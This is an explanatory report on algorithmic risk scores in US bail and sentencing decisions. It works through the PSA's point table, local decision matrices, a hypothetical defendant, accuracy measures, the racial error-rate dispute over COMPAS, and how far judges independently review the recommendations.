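# Algorithmic risk scores in criminal courts where the judge formally decides

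## Where risk scores enter a criminal case and what the judge still decides

A risk assessment instrument is a fixed procedure that uses facts about a defendant, such as age and past convictions, to estimate future misconduct. The resulting number or category is the risk score. American criminal courts use these scores mainly when a judge decides, shortly after an arrest, whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail, and when a judge chooses a sentence after a conviction. A score does not include a recommended action, so many courts add a rule that assigns one to each score (release, cash bail, detention, or diversion from prison). This action is called the recommendation.

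The law leaves the decision to the judge, but lawyers, criminologists and economists disagree about how much the judge decides in practice. The judge may weigh the score against everything else in the file, or may do little more than approve the result that the score and its rule produce.

### The two decisions

A defendant awaiting trial is still legally innocent, and the judge chooses from a short list of options, which Petis (2026), of the think tank R Street Institute, describes in a presentation on bail laws. A defendant released on recognizance promises to return to court and deposits nothing. An unsecured bond, or signature bond, also requires no deposit, but the defendant owes a set sum after missing a court date. The judge can attach conditions such as supervision to a release. Cash bail requires the defendant to deposit money before leaving jail. Under preventive detention, the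 defendant stays in jail and cannot pay to get out. Petis counts only three states that have abolished cash bail.

The law usually lets the judge consider only two risks: that the defendant will not return to court, and that the defendant will commit a new crime in the meantime. In federal court, the judge must order release on recognizance or an unsecured bond unless that would leave the defendant's appearance in doubt or endanger others, according to Golash, Hirsch and Sheehey's monograph on the Bail Reform Act. Kentucky's statute has much the same test. Its existing wording, reprinted in a 2025 Kentucky bill to amend it, required the court to consider whether the defendant was a flight risk, unlikely to appear for trial or likely to be a danger to the public.

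McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, describes a man whom police in Fayette County, Kentucky, arrested in 2018 on drug, traffic and gun charges. The man could not pay the $7,500 bail the judge set and spent 83 days in jail before his trial. McKay notes that defendants can lose their jobs after even a few days in jail, and that jail also makes a conviction more likely because people held there plead guilty more often.

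At sentencing the judge has more to weigh. *Sentencing Factors*, a summary of the federal statute from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Washington, lists four purposes: just punishment for the offense, deterrence, protection of the public from further crimes by the defendant, and training or treatment. A risk score is directly relevant to protecting the public but irrelevant to how much punishment the offense deserves. It may also help with decisions about training or treatment if the instrument covers needs such as addiction or schooling.

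A risk score covers nearly all of the pretrial decision but only part of the sentencing decision, so the same behavior by a judge can mean different things in the two settings. A judge who sends a low-risk robber to prison may fully accept the forecast and still think the crime calls for prison. A judge who jails a low-risk defendant before trial has fewer such explanations. One is that the judge believes the score but rejects the cut-off behind the recommendation. Someone has to choose how much risk justifies jail, and that choice is a value judgment rather than a statistical one.

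### Who produces the score

*Kentucky Pretrial Services Overview* (Darcy, 2026) describes the routine at one of the few statewide pretrial agencies. After the jail books a defendant, a court employee enters the arrest citation and interviews the defendant. A second employee, who specializes in scoring, applies the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which uses published weights and considers age, the current charge and criminal history. Staff must call a judge within 24 hours of booking. The judge, who has the scores, the recommendation, the citation and the defendant's record, decides bail, and staff enter the decision in the system.

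Kentucky releases some defendants before trial based partly on their risk scores, without a judge's decision in the individual case. Under a protocol that became mandatory in January 2017, the state's supreme court lets pretrial staff release low- and moderate-risk defendants charged with nonviolent, nonsexual misdemeanors.

At sentencing, risk scores usually reach the judge through the presentence report, a background report on the convicted person that the judge reads before choosing a sentence. According to *The First Step Act's Missing Prequel* (Whetzel, Anders and colleagues, 2025), the report typically covers the offense, criminal record, family, education, work, drug use, mental health and finances, and the relevant statutes and guidelines. Some states add a risk score. *Using Offender Risk and Needs Assessment Information at Sentencing* (National Center for State Courts, 2011) quotes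 a Tennessee law that requires the board of probation and parole to include the results of a validated instrument.

Formally, the judge may disregard the risk assessment. States have made sentencing instruments advisory rather than presumptive or mandatory, according to *Assessing Risk*, an article in the journal *Judicature*. For bail, Kentucky's existing statute went further by ordering the court to consider the pretrial risk assessment, but it did not require the court to follow it. *About the Public Safety Assessment*, from APPR, the organization that helps courts adopt the PSA, states that the final decision "always lies with the judge". Releases by staff in Kentucky are an exception, and the statement describes judges' authority, not their behavior. Warren, Ballard and Anderson (2026), in *An AI Taxonomy for Criminal Justice*, a report by the research organization RAND, write that these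 instruments are nominally advisory but that their outputs often shape what happens to people.

### From parole tables to the PSA

Statistical prediction in criminal justice is nearly a century old, according to the US Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence and Criminal Justice* (2024). It started with parole, where boards had to guess which prisoners would reoffend if released early. Such forecasts were also central to sentencing until the mid-1970s. Then, according to *Judging Risk*, an article in the *California Law Review*, jurisdictions across the country turned from prediction to retribution, or punishment for the past act. Prediction came back when states sought to lock up fewer people and rely less on money bail.

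The Appeal's *New data suggests risk assessment tools have little impact on pretrial incarceration* reports that Manhattan has used pretrial risk assessment tools for more than 50 years. Kentucky followed in 1976, when it abolished commercial bail bonding, the business of posting a defendant's bail for profit. Employees of the new pretrial agency interviewed defendants in local jails, applied a point scale and telephoned judges. A later version, in force from March 2011 to July 2013, consisted of twelve yes-or-no questions. McKay reproduces this version, in which a new charge while another case was pending added seven points, a prior felony conviction added one, and a total of 14 or more out of 24 meant high risk. Judges saw only the category (low, moderate or high).

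For most of that time, Kentucky judges received only a forecast. In June 2011 the legislature added a recommendation that judges set no money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. This recommendation was separate from the score, whose questions and points did not change.

Two instruments, the PSA and COMPAS, now dominate the discussion. The philanthropy Arnold Ventures developed the PSA using about 750,000 cases from roughly 300 jurisdictions and provides it for free. COMPAS is a proprietary risk and needs instrument from Northpointe, now Equivant, and is used by prisons, probation departments and sentencing courts. It owes much of its fame to *State v. Loomis*, in which Wisconsin's supreme court allowed sentencing judges to consider a COMPAS score as long as the score did not determine the sentence. COMPAS has had a minor role in pretrial work. An older, undated count in *National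 Tools* lists it in 11 counties and the PSA in five states and 59 counties.

Warren and colleagues call risk assessment and prediction the most mature and widely deployed class of algorithms in criminal justice, though they warn that good data on adoption are scarce. The Department of Justice concluded that every state appears to use risk assessment in some form. Petis counts 24 states, including Hawaii, but her count covers only pretrial risk assessment in bail laws, while the Department's also includes probation and parole. The PSA operates statewide in Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah, and APPR reports hundreds of thousands of assessments a year. The Center for Effective Public Policy's *Smart Justice* (2025) adds at least 35 California counties. Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg (2025), in *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment*, tested the instrument across New Mexico's judicial districts.

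Most risk scores are calculated with simple arithmetic. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed the literature and found that most instruments in use rely on older statistical methods rather than machine learning. The PSA's points look like the output of an ordinary regression, rounded to whole numbers, and outside attempts to reconstruct COMPAS suggest that it is also close to a weighted sum. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one real deployment of advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board. This may be partly because criminal records offer few variables, and complex models gain most from rich data. RAND and the Department of Justice still classify these instruments as artificial intelligence because their definitions are based on statistical inference rather than complexity.

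### Agreement and ratification

If the recommendation is release and the judge orders release, the court's data will show a match. The share of such matches across all cases is the agreement rate. A match does not show how the judge reached the decision. The judge may have read the file, formed a view and found that the recommendation was the same, which is independent agreement. Or the judge may have approved the recommendation without an independent judgment that could have come out otherwise, which is ratification. The question about human control of these decisions is how much of the agreement is independent and how much is ratification.

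Judges who decide independently should sometimes depart from the recommendation (many studies call this an override), mostly when the file contains something important that the instrument omits, such as a threat against a witness. If judges merely ratify recommendations, departures should be rare and show no such pattern. A high agreement rate is still weak evidence of ratification, because the PSA uses information that judges would normally consider anyway, and a careful judge will often reach the decision it recommends. Agreement rates can also vary within a court by type of recommendation. *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a digest from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that judges in one American city rejected 12 percent of recommendations to release and 54 percent of recommendations to detain. The detention figure is hard to reconcile with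 routine ratification of detention, while the release figure could reflect either ratification or a large number of easy cases.

A judge's stated reasons are a different kind of clue to whether the judge weighed the case or merely ratified the recommendation. A judge who has worked through the case should be able to name facts beyond the score that support the outcome, and to say what would have changed it. If the judge merely ratified the recommendation, one would expect the reasons to restate the risk category or use stock phrases that would fit any defendant. However, a judge can also write respectable reasons after approving a recommendation on sight.

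A more demanding test is to compare judges' decisions with and without the score. Without it, their decisions should stay about the same if they had been agreeing with it independently, but change if they had been ratifying it. That difference is the effect of the recommendation, and a randomized trial can measure it. *Triage Score* (2026) draws on such a trial in Utah, where only some judges making the first decision after an arrest received the PSA.

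Even this test, which compares decisions made with and without the recommendation, can mislead in both directions. A judge who learns something from a score and changes course has exercised judgment, so an effect does not prove that the judge merely ratified the score. A hurried judge may also sign a recommendation without fully reading the file, when a full reading would have led to the same result. The measured effect is then zero, even though the judge made no independent judgment when given the recommendation.

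Sometimes the judge does not look at the score at all. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), an interview study of 23 judges and other court officials in Pennsylvania, found that judges overwhelmingly ignored the state's sentencing instrument, which they described as useless and a waste of time. They were evidently free to disregard it, and any match between their sentences and its output would be coincidence.

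### Three questions about performance

Much of the public argument over risk scores is about their accuracy, which is a separate matter. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi divide the research into three questions. Y is what the defendant actually does, and X is the set of recorded facts the instrument uses to predict it, so the instrument's prediction is a function f(X). The judge also sees things that nobody recorded for the instrument (U), such as remorse or a gang tattoo, and is affected by noise (ε), such as the defendant's demeanor or the judge's own fatigue. The judge's prediction is therefore g(X, U, ε).

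Predictive validity is how closely the score f(X) matches the outcome Y. A common measure is the AUC, the probability that the instrument ranks a randomly chosen defendant who goes on to misbehave above a randomly chosen one who does not. A coin toss scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. One systematic review found values from 0.64 to 0.73 for six pretrial instruments, including the PSA and COMPAS, which is clearly better than chance but far from perfect.

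The next question, AI-versus-Human, compares f with g. It is much harder to answer because courts record judges' decisions but not their predictions, and sentencing decisions also reflect deterrence and what the defendant deserves. Researchers also face the selective labels problem, because they can observe misconduct on release only for people whom judges released. They therefore cannot tell from the data which detentions were mistaken.

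AI-plus-Human research studies how an algorithm's output affects the decisions of judges who keep the final say, by comparing decisions made with the output to decisions made without it. An algorithm can predict well and still be no better than the judges, and even one that is better will change little if they ignore it.

Only the AI-plus-Human comparison bears directly on ratification, though the comparison of f with g matters for whether judges should depart from the recommendations. On the evidence so far, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that these tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They see no sign of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice and neglect other evidence. The strong studies behind that conclusion cover only a few instruments, nearly all in the United States. The average effect can also be small even if some judges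 approve every recommendation, because others may never read them.

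## How a case file becomes a score and a recommendation

Other people make most of the decisions behind a recommendation before a judge sees it. Researchers choose what to predict and how many points each fact adds, and in many places a local committee chooses the action that goes with each score. A judge who approves the recommendation without further thought adopts those choices. For the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), these choices are public, and the calculation is simple enough to do on paper.

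### The nine inputs of the PSA

The points appear in *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), a short guide from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR). The instrument uses nine facts, all of which court staff can take from the arrest citation and the defendant's record without an interview. From these it separately forecasts failure to appear, new criminal activity and new violent criminal activity.

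| Input | Failure to appear | New criminal activity | New violent criminal activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 22 or younger at arrest | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Current charge is violent | 0 | 0 | 2, or 3 if the defendant is 20 or younger |
| Another charge pending at arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanor conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Prior felony conviction | 1, unless a misdemeanor already added it | 1 | 1, unless a misdemeanor already added it |
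| Prior violent convictions | 0 | 1 for one or two, 2 for three or more | 1 for one or two, 2 for three or more |
| Missed court dates in the past two years | 2 for one, 4 for two or more | 1 for one, 2 for two or more | 0 |
| Missed court date more than two years ago | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Prior sentence to jail or prison | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The software then converts the point totals for failure to appear and new criminal activity into scores from 1 to 6. For failure to appear, which has a maximum of 7 points, 0 points becomes a score of 1, 1 point becomes a 2, 2 points become a 3, 3 or 4 points become a 4, 5 or 6 points become a 5, and 7 points become a 6. For new criminal activity, which has a maximum of 13 points, 0 points becomes a score of 1, 1 or 2 points become a 2, 3 or 4 points become a 3, 5 or 6 points become a 4, 7 or 8 points become a 5, and 9 or more points become a 6. For violence, the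 judge sees a "violence flag" instead of a six-level score if the total is 4 or more out of 7.

Whether an answer is yes depends on how the terms are defined. A missed hearing counts as a failure to appear only if the court responded with a warrant or something similar. An arrest by citation, in which police issue a summons and release the person, counts as new criminal activity, as does an arrest that leads to jail. Staff answer the questions from the adult record, according to Utah Courts' *Public Safety Assessment Risk Factor and Outcome Definitions* (2018). A prior sentence to incarceration counts only if it was for at least 14 days, according to the *PSA Scoring Grids* from the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL).

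Although the sums are easy, Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) prohibit manual scoring, to avoid human error. They also forbid courts to merge the three results into one number and require the report to show the answer to each of the nine questions. A judge who reads the whole report can therefore see which answers produced a score and can spot a wrong one, such as a conviction that belongs to someone else. In the Utah trial behind *Triage Score*, automation left some people without a PSA because the state's software could not read their out-of-state records.

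The weights come from cases in which judges had released the defendant. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Pretrial Readiness* puts the original collection at 1.5 million cases, about half of them usable. In the others, the defendant had stayed in jail or the data were incomplete. Leaving out the jailed defendants introduced the selective labels problem when the instrument was first built.

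### One defendant, four recommendations

Police arrest Alan Reed, a hypothetical 30-year-old, for selling a small amount of cocaine. He has an open shoplifting case, in which he has missed two court dates over the past year. He also has one earlier conviction, for misdemeanor theft, with a sentence of 30 days in jail.

For failure to appear, Reed gets 1 point for the open case, 1 for the conviction and 4 for the missed dates. His total of 6 converts to a score of 5. For new criminal activity, he gets 3 points for the open case, 1 for the conviction, 2 for the missed dates and 2 for the jail sentence. That total of 8 also converts to a score of 5. His violence total is 2, from the open case and the conviction, so he gets no flag.

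A decision matrix turns these scores into a recommendation. It is a locally chosen table with one score along each side and an action in each cell. The PSA's version has usually been called the Decision-Making Framework, and APPR now calls it the Release Conditions Matrix. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (Yacoby, Green and colleagues, 2022) explains that every jurisdiction uses the same PSA scoring, but local officials choose the recommendation for each pair of scores.

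Four such matrices give four different results for Reed. Utah's comes from Utah Courts' *Decision Making Framework* (2018), New Jersey's from New Jersey Courts' *Pretrial Release Recommendation Decision Making Framework (DMF)* (2024), and New Orleans' from City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model* (undated). *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) describes the rule used in a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. That rule recommends a signature bond if both scores are below 5 and cash bail otherwise. The last two columns of the table change one fact about Reed at a time.

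| Matrix | Reed as described (scores 5 and 5) | If his jail sentence had been 10 days (5 and 4) | If he were 22 (5 and 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah | Release with conditions, level 4 of 5 | Release with conditions, level 3 of 5 | Release with conditions, level 5 of 5 |
| New Jersey | Release with frequent contact, plus home detention or electronic monitoring | Release with frequent contact only | No release recommended |
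| New Orleans | Detention hearing | Release with intensive supervision | Detention hearing |
| Dane County | Cash bail | Cash bail | Cash bail |

If judges in all four places followed the recommendation, Reed would go home in Utah, wear an ankle monitor or stay in his house in New Jersey, have a detention hearing in New Orleans, and need money to be released in Dane County, all on identical forecasts. The table shows how little the score alone determines the recommendation, but it doesn't describe current practice, because the matrices date from different years and Dane County has since changed its own.

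The table also shows that a small difference in a defendant's record can change the recommendation. If Reed's old jail sentence had been 20 days shorter, it would have fallen below the 14-day cutoff, Reed would have had 2 fewer points, and the recommendation in New Orleans would have been supervised release instead of a detention hearing. A judge who knows the cutoffs has a reason to look harder at a defendant who is close to one, but if the printout shows only "5", the judge cannot see that Reed's 8 points are one short of a 6.

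Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR) advises against including two of the table's actions, detention and cash bail, in a matrix. Its *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* leaves out detention because federal and state law determine who is eligible for it, and because the matrix is meant to be used only after the judge has decided on release. The guide leaves out cash bail because of constitutional objections and a lack of evidence that it works. Utah's matrix follows this design. It recommends release conditions that a judge could ratify, but it never recommends jail. Each of the other three matrices includes a recommendation against release, a detention hearing or cash bail.

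The guide suggests that judges, prosecutors, defense lawyers, police, jail staff and victim services staff decide together what goes in each cell, with a typical defendant in mind. Orleans Parish Criminal District Court's *Public Safety Assessment Bench Card* (2024) describes the New Orleans release and supervision matrix as made for and by the court's own judicial officers, with local stakeholders. This complicates the idea that judges who follow the matrix merely ratify its recommendation, because those who helped write it used their discretion in advance, for all defendants at once. Judges who joined the court later had no such opportunity.

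### When the charge overrules the score

The PSA gives almost no weight to how serious the current charge is. Whether the charge is violent affects only the violence flag, so a person with a clean record who faces a first-degree violent charge can score very low on both main scales. Many local committees therefore add rules about charges.

New Jersey's rules are the most elaborate of the four. Its procedure has twelve steps and first uses the matrix in the ninth. Murder, certain other grave crimes and a list of firearm offenses lead to "No Release Recommended" whatever the scores. So do two earlier arrests with charges still open and, at least provisionally, a violence flag combined with a violent charge. If a case reaches the matrix, some charges then raise the result by one level. In the last step, the recommendation drops to supervised release if the law does not permit detention for the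 charge.

In New Orleans, the same flag instead raises the defendant by one risk level. Ben-Michael and colleagues report that in Dane County it automatically led to a recommendation of cash bail, as did several serious violent charges and extradition from elsewhere.

These rules affect how to interpret an agreement rate. When a New Jersey judge detains a man accused of murder, the decision matches the recommendation, but this doesn't show whether the judge trusts the statistical forecast, because the forecast played no part in the recommendation. APPR's guide warns local committees to keep such exceptions few, because otherwise they may overshadow the rule. Any study that counts agreement needs to separate recommendations based on the scores from those based on the charge.

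### Kentucky's older point table

Kentucky's twelve-question instrument of 2011 to 2013 gave only one total score. A score of 0 to 5 was low risk, 6 to 13 was moderate and 14 to 24 was high. An open case was worth seven points, so everyone who had one was rated at least a moderate risk. Reed would have started with those seven points and needed seven more to be rated high risk.

A single total combines the risk of missing court with the risk of committing a new crime. One defendant might reach 14 points mainly through missed court dates and another mainly through past crimes, and the judge would see "high" for both. The PSA scores the two risks separately, which matters if a text reminder is the remedy for forgetting a hearing.

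The older system also depended more on what defendants told the staff. According to Kentucky Pretrial Services' *Pretrial Reform in Kentucky* (2013), the jail interviews were voluntary, and officers checked the answers and the criminal record before scoring. The agency recommended releasing every low-risk defendant on recognizance or a bond that required no money, and releasing moderate- and high-risk defendants under supervision, also without requiring money.

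The state legislature's 2011 recommendation against money bail covered only low and moderate risk, so it applied to a defendant with 13 points but not to one with 14. A single answer could make that difference, and researchers have since used this cutoff to measure how much the recommendation changed judges' decisions.

Kentucky kept its three categories when it changed instruments. State law requires a risk level, so the state uses a version of the PSA that produces levels such as low, moderate and high, according to a Stanford Law School fact sheet (2019). Christopher Lowenkamp, a researcher, designed those levels, which add another layer of cutoffs to the PSA's own.

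### How COMPAS works

COMPAS draws on far more information than the PSA, and outsiders can check much less of the result. A corrections employee combines the criminal record with answers from an interview or questionnaire. The version that the news organization ProPublica obtained and published had 137 items. Many concerned arrests, convictions and past probation failures. Others covered family, friends, housing, school, work, drug use, boredom and attitudes, such as whether the person believes the hungry have a right to steal.

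Wisconsin judges saw the risk results as three bars in a chart, one each for pretrial recidivism, general recidivism and violent recidivism, on a scale from 1 to 10. Scores of 1 to 4 are usually read as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. A separate part of the assessment covered needs such as addiction treatment.

The ten-point number is a rank. Northpointe compares the person's raw score with those of a reference group and reports which tenth of the group it falls in. An 8 means the person scored higher than roughly 70 percent of that group. It does not mean an 80 percent chance of a new crime, and the rank does not measure how often people with an 8 reoffend. The same answers can produce a different number if the company uses a different reference group.

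Northpointe has published the inputs to some of its scales. The violent recidivism scale combines age, age at first arrest, history of violence, history of breaking supervision rules, and problems with work and education, each multiplied by a weight. The company withholds the weights as a trade secret, and the defendant in *Loomis* later made that secrecy part of his due process argument.

A judge can check a PSA score more easily than a COMPAS score. Anyone with the point table can recompute Reed's PSA in a minute and see that the missed court dates matter most to his failure-to-appear score. With COMPAS, a judge can ask whether an answer on the questionnaire is wrong, but cannot work out whether correcting it would lower an 8 to a 7 or to a 5. The COMPAS bars also come without anything like New Jersey's twelve steps, so the judge gets no recommended sentence for an 8.

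### What the statistics cannot choose

One of the most important choices in these systems, though it looks like a technical detail, is which outcome to predict. The PSA predicts arrests, and an arrest is an imperfect sign of a crime. Many crimes never come to police attention, and the number that do depends partly on how many officers work in a neighborhood. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put more trust in studies of missed court dates and broken parole conditions, because those outcomes depend less on police resources.

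The PSA's score for new criminal activity counts an arrest for shoplifting the same as an arrest for burglary. The PSA also may not forecast the particular danger a judge is worried about. In domestic violence cases, for example, the Orleans Parish Criminal District Court tells its judges that the PSA does not predict lethality, and points them to a separate checklist that many police agencies fill in.

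Someone then has to decide what level of risk counts as high. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi ask whether the cutoff should be a 20, 35 or 45 percent chance of reoffending, and whether it should be lower for violent crimes. A lower cutoff misses fewer people who will reoffend, but labels more people dangerous who would not have reoffended. Data can show the size of each group, but not how many needless detentions are worth one prevented crime.

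Local committees often make this choice with limited information. In the places where researchers developed and tested the PSA, a score of 1 on each scale corresponded to a success rate of about 90 percent, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research. A county that is just starting does not know its own rate for any score but still has to fill in the cells. The guide tells counties to collect results and revise the matrix later.

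The action in each cell needs its own evidence. *Triage Score* points out that a risk score predicts what will happen if the court does not intervene, not what an intervention would change. The paper divides defendants into four groups. Some would not be rearrested with or without cash bail, some would be rearrested either way, some would be rearrested only without bail, and some would be rearrested only because of it. Bail prevents crime only in the third group, and the score does not identify who belongs to it, because defendants with the same score can fall into different groups.

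In the research that APPR summarizes for local committees, court date reminders improve appearance rates by roughly 30 to 50 percent. Two studies found that monitoring helped higher-risk defendants come to court, but studies have generally not found that it reduces arrests. Cash bail improved neither appearance nor safety in the adequate studies. APPR promotes bail reform, so this is an advocate's summary. If it is roughly right, the best-supported response to Reed's main problem, his missed hearings, is a text message reminder, which costs far less than the home detention or electronic monitoring attached to his scores in New Jersey. A judge there could therefore accept the forecast and still have a good reason to depart from the recommendation.

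### How accurate the scores are

*Predictive Validity of Pretrial Risk Assessments* (Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues, 2021) reviews 11 studies, in which the AUC for pretrial instruments ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. An AUC in this range means that if we take 100 pairs of released defendants in which only one person got into trouble, that person has the higher score in about 64 to 73 pairs, counting ties as half.

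Fazel, Burghart and colleagues (2022), in *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing*, searched for validation studies of 11 widely used instruments and found 36, covering nearly 600,000 people. The 16 studies that had more than 500 participants and no involvement from the instrument's developers reported AUCs between 0.57 and 0.75. Smaller studies and developers' own studies tended to report higher figures.

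The two reviews describe overlapping numbers in very different words. Desmarais and colleagues call the predictive validity of pretrial instruments good to excellent, while Fazel and colleagues call the performance of sentencing instruments poor to moderate. This is partly because researchers disagree about what counts as a good AUC, and Fazel and colleagues decline to use fixed labels for it. The adjectives are therefore of little use. An instrument that gets 65 or 70 pairs right out of 100 does better than chance, but it will still be wrong about many individuals.

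A good ranking also doesn't show how likely people labeled "high risk" are to reoffend. Calibration measures this by comparing the predicted rate of misconduct with the actual one. If an instrument predicts a 10 percent risk for a group, about 10 percent of the group should reoffend. Fazel and colleagues explain that an instrument could rank people perfectly, and have the same AUC, whether the true rate in its high-risk category was 30 percent or 70 percent. Only two of their 36 studies reported calibration, both for an instrument that predicts sexual offenses. In one, it predicted almost twice as many new offenses as occurred.

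A judge deciding whether to jail Reed needs above all to know how many people like him come back to court. Knowing that he ranks above most other defendants doesn't help with that decision. Most validation studies do not report how many return in a form the judge can use.

The evidence is thinnest for some of the instruments that matter most here. Fazel and colleagues found three studies of COMPAS, only one of them large and independent. That study covered about 25,000 people on parole in the United States. The other two covered people on probation and men leaving assessment and treatment centers, so none of the three used scores taken at sentencing. The review found no eligible study of the Nonviolent Risk Assessment, which Virginia uses to recommend diversion from prison. Of the 16 large independent studies in the review, 14 had a high risk of bias. One common fault was that researchers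 could see new offenses only in the same state, so they counted a person who moved away and reoffended as not having reoffended.

*Triage Score* reports newer figures from Utah, drawn from cases in which judges decided without seeing the PSA but the researchers knew what it would have recommended. Among defendants whom the judges released on recognizance, 9.8 percent of those for whom the PSA also favored it had a new arrest or citation within two years, compared with about 17 percent of the others. The second group was clearly at higher risk, but about five in six people in it had no new arrest or citation. The comparison is imperfect because judges chose whom to release on recognizance and may have excluded the most worrying defendants from the second group.

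### The dispute over error rates by race

In 2016 ProPublica reporters compared the COMPAS scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. They counted a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45 percent of Black defendants and 23 percent of white defendants had a medium or high score. Among those who did reoffend, 28 percent of Black defendants and 48 percent of white defendants had a low score. ProPublica concluded that the instrument was biased against Black people.

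Northpointe replied that the reporters had used the wrong test. It argued that a judge sees the score and needs to know what it means, so the test should compare how often Black and white defendants with similar scores reoffend. Among defendants with a medium or high score, 63 percent of Black defendants and 59 percent of white defendants reoffended. The label meant nearly the same thing for both groups, and the small difference did not suggest that COMPAS exaggerated Black defendants' risk.

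Both sets of percentages come from the same data, and both are correct. ProPublica calculated what share of the defendants who did not reoffend had been labeled high risk, while Northpointe calculated what share of those labeled high risk went on to reoffend. The two answers differ because the base rate, the share of each group that reoffends, was 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants in these data.

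Suppose an instrument sorts 1,000 people from each of two groups, A and B, into high and low risk. In both groups, 60 percent of the people labeled high risk are later rearrested, and so are 20 percent of those labeled low risk, so the labels are perfectly calibrated. The only difference is that 400 people in group A are rearrested and 300 in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled high risk | 500 | 250 |
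| Rearrested among those labeled high risk | 300 of 500 (60%) | 150 of 250 (60%) |
| Rearrested among those labeled low risk | 100 of 500 (20%) | 150 of 750 (20%) |
| Labeled high risk among those not rearrested | 200 of 600 (33%) | 100 of 700 (14%) |
| Labeled low risk among those rearrested | 100 of 400 (25%) | 150 of 300 (50%) |

A person in group A who would not have been rearrested is more than twice as likely to be labeled high-risk as such a person in the other group, even though nobody treated group A differently. More of group A's members are labeled high-risk because more of them are rearrested, and 40 percent of the people with that label, in either group, are not rearrested. The instrument in the example predicts about as well as real ones, with AUCs of 0.71 and 0.68.

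Suppose a court requires equal error rates, so the labels in group B are adjusted until its error rates match group A's. The high-risk label must then cover 225 of the 300 people in group B who are rearrested and about 233 of the 700 who are not. Of those labeled high risk, 49 percent would be rearrested in group B, compared with 60 percent in group A, so the label a judge sees would mean a different likelihood of rearrest depending on the defendant's group.

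The general rule fits in one line. Let p be the base rate, v the share of people labeled high risk who are rearrested, and t the share of rearrested people who had the high-risk label. The false positive rate, which is the share of people not rearrested who had the label anyway, is then

p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × t.

If two groups have the same predictive value (v) and true positive rate (t) but different base rates (p), their false positive rates must differ, unless the instrument never labels anyone wrongly or never catches anyone. With real instruments and unequal base rates, a high-risk label can therefore imply the same likelihood in both groups, or the groups can have equal error rates, but not both. Neither a better formula nor publishing COMPAS's weights would remove this conflict.

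Researchers disagree about which standard should count. Lawson et al. (2024) distinguish test bias, where a score works differently for different groups, from disparate impact, where the consequences are unequal. Northpointe's figures are relevant to test bias, but they don't resolve the complaint that errors fall more heavily on Black defendants who would have stayed out of trouble. Desmarais and colleagues note that other academics have criticized and rebutted ProPublica's analysis, which covered one instrument in one county. In their own review, predictive validity was generally similar across racial groups, although three comparisons showed notably lower validity for defendants of color. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reply that this conclusion relies on the kind of test Northpointe used, and that comparing error rates might have given a different result.

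The base rates are also open to challenge, because both sides in the Broward County dispute relied on police and court records. If the police arrest Black residents more often than white residents for the same conduct, part of the gap in base rates reflects policing rather than conduct, and a score can be perfectly calibrated to arrests while overstating the danger that Black defendants pose. Leaving race out of the inputs does not solve this. The PSA does not use race, but it adds two points for being 22 or younger, and Black defendants in American data tend to be younger than white defendants. Prior convictions and open cases also bring the effects of past policing into the score.

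## What the judge sees, how long the decision takes and how judges say they use scores

To review a recommendation independently, a judge needs facts that the instrument leaves out and time to think about them. Courts differ widely in how much of each they provide. Some judges hear lawyers argue about release before deciding, while others decide alone from a file on a screen.

### Three ways to decide

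*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied a large mid-Atlantic city where judges generally decided before the hearing. The court ran day and night, and about 60 judges took turns on the bench. For each case, the judge received a written report with the recommendation, a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court, another for the risk of a new arrest, and the facts behind both scores. The city had built its own instrument instead of using the PSA. The defendant then appeared by video from the jail, and the judge announced the decision. Hearings generally lasted less than five minutes. The judge typically asked no questions, and the prosecutor was almost never there.

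The report also contained facts that the city's instrument did not use, such as a full description of the charges and the defendant's address and telephone number. A pretrial officer could add concerns and, with a supervisor's approval, propose a different outcome. Officers proposed a different outcome in about 8 percent of cases, nearly always detention. In one example, the algorithm recommended release with regular in-person reporting for a homeless defendant charged with endangering the welfare of children. The officer proposed a harsher outcome, citing a threat to others, signs of mental illness and the fact that the defendant was already on release for similar charges.

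A judge who accepted that proposal would have departed from the algorithm's recommendation, but perhaps with no more independent thought than a judge who accepts the algorithm's. Some judges who depart from the algorithm may therefore just be approving the officer's choice.

In the four Utah counties that *Triage Score* covers, the judge makes the first decision without a hearing. The judge logs in to an online system and decides whether the police had probable cause for the arrest, along with release and bail. The file contains the charges and a one- or two-paragraph sworn statement about the arrest, almost always from the arresting officer. The judge can search for the defendant's criminal record online but chooses how far to look. During the study, some files also included the PSA. The judge can order release on recognizance, low or high cash bail, or jail without bail. A later hearing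 can change the decision.

The officer's statement gives the Utah judge an account of what allegedly happened, which the PSA leaves out apart from whether the charge is violent. But the account comes from the police, and nobody has yet spoken for the defendant. An arresting officer has much more reason to mention a threat to a witness than the defendant's steady job.

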